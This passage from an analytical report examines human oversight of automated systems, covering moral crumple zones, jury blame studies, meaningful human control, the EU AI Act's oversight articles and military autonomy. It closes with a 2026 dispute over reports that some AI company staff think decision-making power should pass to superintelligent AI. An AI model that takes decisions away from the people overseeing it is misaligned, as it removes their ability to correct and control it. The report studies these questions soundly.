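In a 37-hour week, that is about two hours less administration and two hours more assurance. The model mostly filled any other time with routine reporting and monitoring. It did not consistently move people towards work that AI does badly, but Ledingham and colleagues had not instructed it to. The result is therefore a warning about leaving job design to a language model with a vague goal, but weak evidence about what a good manager would do.

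The researchers also had the model redesign 80 teams while reducing their size. It cut the number of different roles by 17.7 per cent and the number of people by 6.4 per cent, with the losses among junior and middle grades. Those who stayed had broader jobs. Gong and Png's theory of specialisation would suggest the opposite. The result is closer to the possibility raised by Demirer, Horton and colleagues that AI lets one worker cover more tasks. The cuts would also leave fewer junior posts in which people could learn to do the checking.

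### Discretion or approval

Developers have gained discretion most clearly in planning software projects. When a developer decides what an agent should build, which files it must leave alone and when the work is finished, her choices govern far more code than she could write herself. AI also helped some people return to work they had largely given up. At the company that doubled its output, managers' own output rose by an estimated 86 per cent when they started using AI, the largest increase of any group. Whether this counts as augmentation depends on whether the software improved, which nobody measured.

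Pilots became responsible for systems the flight engineer used to manage, but instructions for handling most faults now appear on a screen. Pilots therefore make a wider range of decisions, with less freedom in each. For foreseen faults, following the instructions is probably safer than having two busy pilots work out a response.

Remote agents have the least discretion. The software determines when to request their input and can reject their suggestions. Those suggestions can still change what a car does, as the school bus incident showed.

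Silent approval of code is the closest of these jobs to a formality, but a reviewer who says nothing may have read the change closely and found nothing wrong. If reviewers were influencing the code, one sign would be that they rejected more changes. The share of changes merged into the company's code did fall, from 91 to 85 per cent, but developers may have abandoned more of their own changes. Planting errors, as Margondai and colleagues recommend, would be a better test, and a firm could do it without slowing its developers much.

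People generally have more discretion when they decide before the machine starts than when they review finished work while more waits in a queue. But they can end up merely approving plans, too. Some developers in the threads Park and colleagues studied had one agent write the plan and another criticise it until the two agreed. Such a plan can help a developer who has thought hard about the goal find gaps in her own ideas, but if she merely accepts it, she gives up the decision that gave her the most influence over the result.

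## Who is responsible for decisions machines help to make

In most jobs, the person who does a task also has authority over the outcome and takes the blame if it goes wrong. Automation can take away the task and most of the authority but leave the person with the blame. For example, a developer may accept a machine's plan after barely reading it, and her colleagues may still blame her when the software fails.

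Suppose the machine in the claims office settles 300 routine claims a day and the insurer has one officer sign them all. In an eight-hour day, she has 96 seconds for each. If the machine gets 2 per cent of them wrong, six mistakes a day go out under her signature unless she finds them. She no longer settles these claims. She may refuse any of them, but she has little chance of knowing which to refuse. When a claimant complains, the file shows that she approved the decision.

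### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title term for situations in which an operator with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted automatic braking while its own software was driving, and that braking would probably have stopped the car in time. Soon after the crash, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company.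 The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The driver was partly to blame. Her task was to watch the road, and the police concluded that she had been streaming a television show instead. But Uber had assigned her hours of uneventful monitoring, which people do badly, and had removed a safeguard that did not depend on her attention. The people who made those choices had at least as much control over the outcome as she did.

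Rules can put the blame on the human operator without anyone intending it. American regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for an aircraft, however much of the flying a computer does. For certification, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the hand-over leads to an accident, as on Air France flight 447, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed.

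Elish does not think operators are blamed after every accident. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known cases. When technicians typed commands in a certain way, the machine delivered radiation but displayed an error, so they gave the dose again. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have seen the malfunction. She also notes that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Operators seem most likely to be blamed when an accident makes headlines at once and they could visibly have done something to prevent it.

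Her evidence is a few famous accidents and the news coverage of them, so it cannot show how often operators take blame that belongs elsewhere. She also describes public perception rather than legal liability.

The main argument for holding the operator responsible is that somebody has to answer for harm. If responsibility is spread over everyone who designed, bought and ran a system, an injured person may find nobody who will accept any of it. An operator who expects to answer for mistakes may also check more carefully. Elish partly agrees, since she thinks it reasonable to hold people accountable for what machines cannot answer for. But the argument shows only that a named person should be responsible, and that person need not be the operator. The insurer could name the manager who decided that 96 seconds was enough for a claim. That would probably improve safety more, because the manager,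 unlike the officer, can change the time allowed.

### Blame in experiments

Experiments with hypothetical accidents support Elish's suspicion in one respect. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people to judge cases in which a person and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one had made an error, people blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. When both had made errors, as in the Uber crash, people blamed the machine less.

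Operators also need to know whether they will be penalised more for following a machine or for overruling it. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* with 2,000 American adults as potential jurors. Each read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI system's advice and whose patient was then harmed. If the system advised standard treatment, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice. If it advised an unusual treatment, they were not similarly lenient towards a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard treatment.

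In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked mock jurors to consider a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. The jurors sided with the patient more often if an AI system had flagged the abnormality than if the system had also missed it.

These reactions are understandable, because ignoring a warning is evidence of carelessness, but they could distort decisions. Suppose that whenever a doctor and a machine disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the doctor is right 60 per cent of the time. If she would be blamed twice as much for wrongly overruling the machine as for wrongly following it, her expected blame is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for overruling and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for following. She therefore protects herself by following advice that is probably wrong. Overruling would bring less expected blame only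 if she were right in more than two-thirds of such disagreements.

The participants in these studies read short descriptions and answered alone. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other, so the size of the effects in court may be quite different.

### When a decision is the operator's own

It is fair to treat a decision as the operator's own if five conditions hold:

- Information: she can see what the machine did and what it left out.
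- Time: she can examine the case before the decision takes effect.
- Competence: she can recognise a wrong answer.
- Power to refuse: her refusal changes the outcome.
- No penalty for refusing: she does not pay for it in missed targets, extra paperwork or greater blame.

Wu and colleagues' account of meaningful review already includes the first four. The fifth is easy to overlook because the penalty is often small. If an officer has to write a paragraph to refuse a claim but only tick a box to approve it, she will approve more claims when she is busy.

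People who have authority over a machine but lack information about its state can do more harm than if they had no authority. In Elish's account of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away. No instrument showed the operators directly how much was left, so they had to infer it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water. They had full authority over the emergency pumps and shut them off, which made the accident worse.

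An operator can also be at fault for lacking one of these conditions. An officer who skipped the training has less excuse for missing an error than one whose employer never offered it.

### Meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) start with the whole system rather than the operator. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments endorsed it before anyone had worked out what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a person's presence is not enough, since someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on controls very little.

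Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people control an action if the process that led to it would have responded to a strong reason to act otherwise, and if that process is their own. A person with a severe phobia may fail the first test, and a victim of brainwashing may fail the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process, which gives them two conditions.

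The first condition is tracking, which means that the system's behaviour has to change when the relevant facts or the relevant people's moral reasons change. Software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies failed this condition. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and the software was detecting the snow. It gave the right answers, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A system's good results so far are therefore weak evidence that people control it.

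The second is tracing, which requires at least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system to understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Responsibility can trace back to an earlier time, as it does for a drunk driver who could not control the car but chose to drink before driving. It can also trace back to other people. A pilot should check before a flight that the equipment will let her do her duty, but she has to rely on engineers and inspectors, and may not be responsible if they failed in their own duties.

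The five conditions and these two can lead to different conclusions. The officer with 96 seconds per claim does not make the decisions she signs. The claims system could still be under meaningful human control, and the decisions would be those of the manager who set it up, if the system responds to the right features of each claim and the manager knows its error rate and accepts that he will have to answer for it. An officer might also have all the time she wanted for a claim while nobody at the insurer understood what the software does with the others.

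Sometimes no one meets the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Tracing requires someone who both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for it, and neither group does both. Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. A responsibility gap and a moral crumple zone can easily occur together, because the public will look for someone to blame and the operator is the nearest person.

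The account's weak point is the word "relevant". A benefits office may want its software to respond to the risk of fraud, while claimants want it to respond to need. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people can disagree about whose reasons count, and that a system under meaningful human control may serve bad ends. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon unlawfully is guilty because he has control of it.

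### Rules that require a human reviewer

Governments have mostly chosen the simpler course of requiring a person to review what a machine recommends. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and others require meaningful human involvement.

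Green finds two flaws in policies that require human oversight of algorithms. First, people cannot do what the policies expect. They follow bad recommendations, as in the experiments on automation bias, and choose poorly which ones to override. Second, policies that do not work still reassure the public, so they help agencies adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, and they shift blame from the agency and the software company to the frontline official. A ban on solely automated decisions is especially easy to satisfy, because an agency only has to add someone who approves them.

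He would put the burden on institutions instead. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve that justification before the agency could use it.

One reply is that Green's evidence applies only to badly designed oversight. He concedes that oversight could be improved, and the Swedish trial of breast cancer screening has since shown that radiologists can work well with AI when the arrangement suits them. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) propose in *Rethinking the Loop* that human oversight of the AI used in public benefits should extend beyond reviewing single decisions. People could, for instance, also test a system before an agency buys it and hear appeals afterwards. The proposal drew on a workshop of advocates, officials and legal and technical experts.

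Another reply is that catching errors is only one purpose of review. Someone who has lost her benefits may want to explain her situation to an official who can act on it, even if officials are no more accurate than the software on average. This is a good reason to keep an official available, but it supports a right of appeal better than it supports requiring an official to sign every file.

Green's proposal does not conflict with either reply, since an agency with evidence that its reviewers are effective could keep them. Its main drawback is that an agency must continue with its existing procedure, which may be worse than the algorithm, while it gathers evidence and waits for approval. Legislators have shown little sign of following him so far. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, writes that keeping a human in the loop is becoming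 the default safeguard in American policy on public-sector AI, in the White House's national framework and in new state legislation.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has more detailed requirements. They apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess job applicants or decide who is eligible for public benefits. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. Providers, the companies that put a system on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

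- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where the law considers it disproportionate.

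The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, which should make it easier to trace a decision later.

Together, the two articles meet some of the conditions for a decision to be the operator's own much better than others.

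| Condition | What Articles 14 and 26 require |
|---|---|
| Information | Overseers can understand the system's limits and interpret its output |
| Time | Nothing specific, though "support" might include it |
| Competence | Deployers choose competent, trained people |
| Power to refuse | Overseers can disregard, reverse or stop the system, and have authority to do so |
| No penalty for refusing | Nothing specific |

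The omission of time matters most because Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the oversight measures. An insurer could train its officer, give her full authority to refuse, and still allow her only 96 seconds for each claim. A regulator might decide that this oversight is ineffective, but would have to rely on general wording to argue this.

The provision on automation bias has a similar weakness. It calls for overseers to stay aware of the bias, but someone who knows about it may still lack the time to resist it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act concentrates on providers and does not deal adequately with two causes of the bias, the design of the system and the setting in which people use it. A provider can warn about the bias in the manual but does not control the overseers' workload, which the deployer sets.

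These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them by amending the Act. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Regulators and courts have therefore not yet shown how they will interpret effective oversight.

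### Military teams

The American directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (US Department of Defense, 2023) requires autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level may depend on the weapon and the situation, and the directive does not require a person to approve each attack. The people who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must take appropriate care and obey the law of war.

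This approach places much of the human judgement before the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar proposal, that commanders keep enough control if they follow procedures such as NATO's for selecting targets, even if nobody is involved when the weapon strikes. Critics of autonomous weapons answer that a person has to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can exercise control from a distance, but they doubt that procedure alone secures it. A commander would have to assess, among other things, the weapon's accuracy, whether civilians might be nearby, whether the enemy could tamper with the software, and whether anyone could switch the weapon off in time, and may not be able to do this even if a rule makes them responsible for it.

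In *What, Why and When?* (2024), Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto reviewed military human-machine teams for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. Their review is independent of American doctrine, although the Swiss defence department's technology agency commissioned it. They report that people still operate these systems either "in the loop", where they approve actions, or "on the loop", where they supervise and can intervene. Armed forces do this for practical as well as ethical reasons, since AI systems can fail in surprising ways and enemies can deceive them. They also question the word "team", as Shneiderman does.

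Its account of why armed forces want more autonomy shows how fragile this arrangement is. They want machines that keep working when the enemy cuts communications, speed up operations, and spare soldiers the strain of controlling many robots at once. Each aim weakens one of the conditions for a decision to be the operator's own: she cannot refuse without communications, has less time at higher speed, and knows less about each robot when there are more of them. If armed forces pursue these aims, more responsibility will have to rest with the commanders who send the machines out and the officials who approve them.

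### Handing over tasks and handing over government

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about how far people should hand decisions to machines. On 25 November, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to give decision-making power to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) and think that in many cases it should. Axios also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about letting AI make life-critical decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued for keeping people in charge, though neither named Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

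Amodei called the idea that he wanted people to give up their free will "absurd", according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

A driverless car makes life-and-death decisions too fast for anyone to review. But people still decide whether such cars may use the roads and what rules they must follow, and they can withdraw permission. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, the car could be under meaningful human control without anyone at the wheel, as long as it responds to the right reasons and someone who understands it accepts responsibility.

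The distinction between augmenting and replacing human judgement is harder to apply when the task is deciding what happens to other people. Software that determines who receives a disability benefit is doing part of the work of government. People may remain formally in charge, because an official may review each case and a legislature may be able to change the rules. Their control in practice depends on whether the official has the time and information to refuse the software's decisions, and whether the legislature learns how the software makes them.
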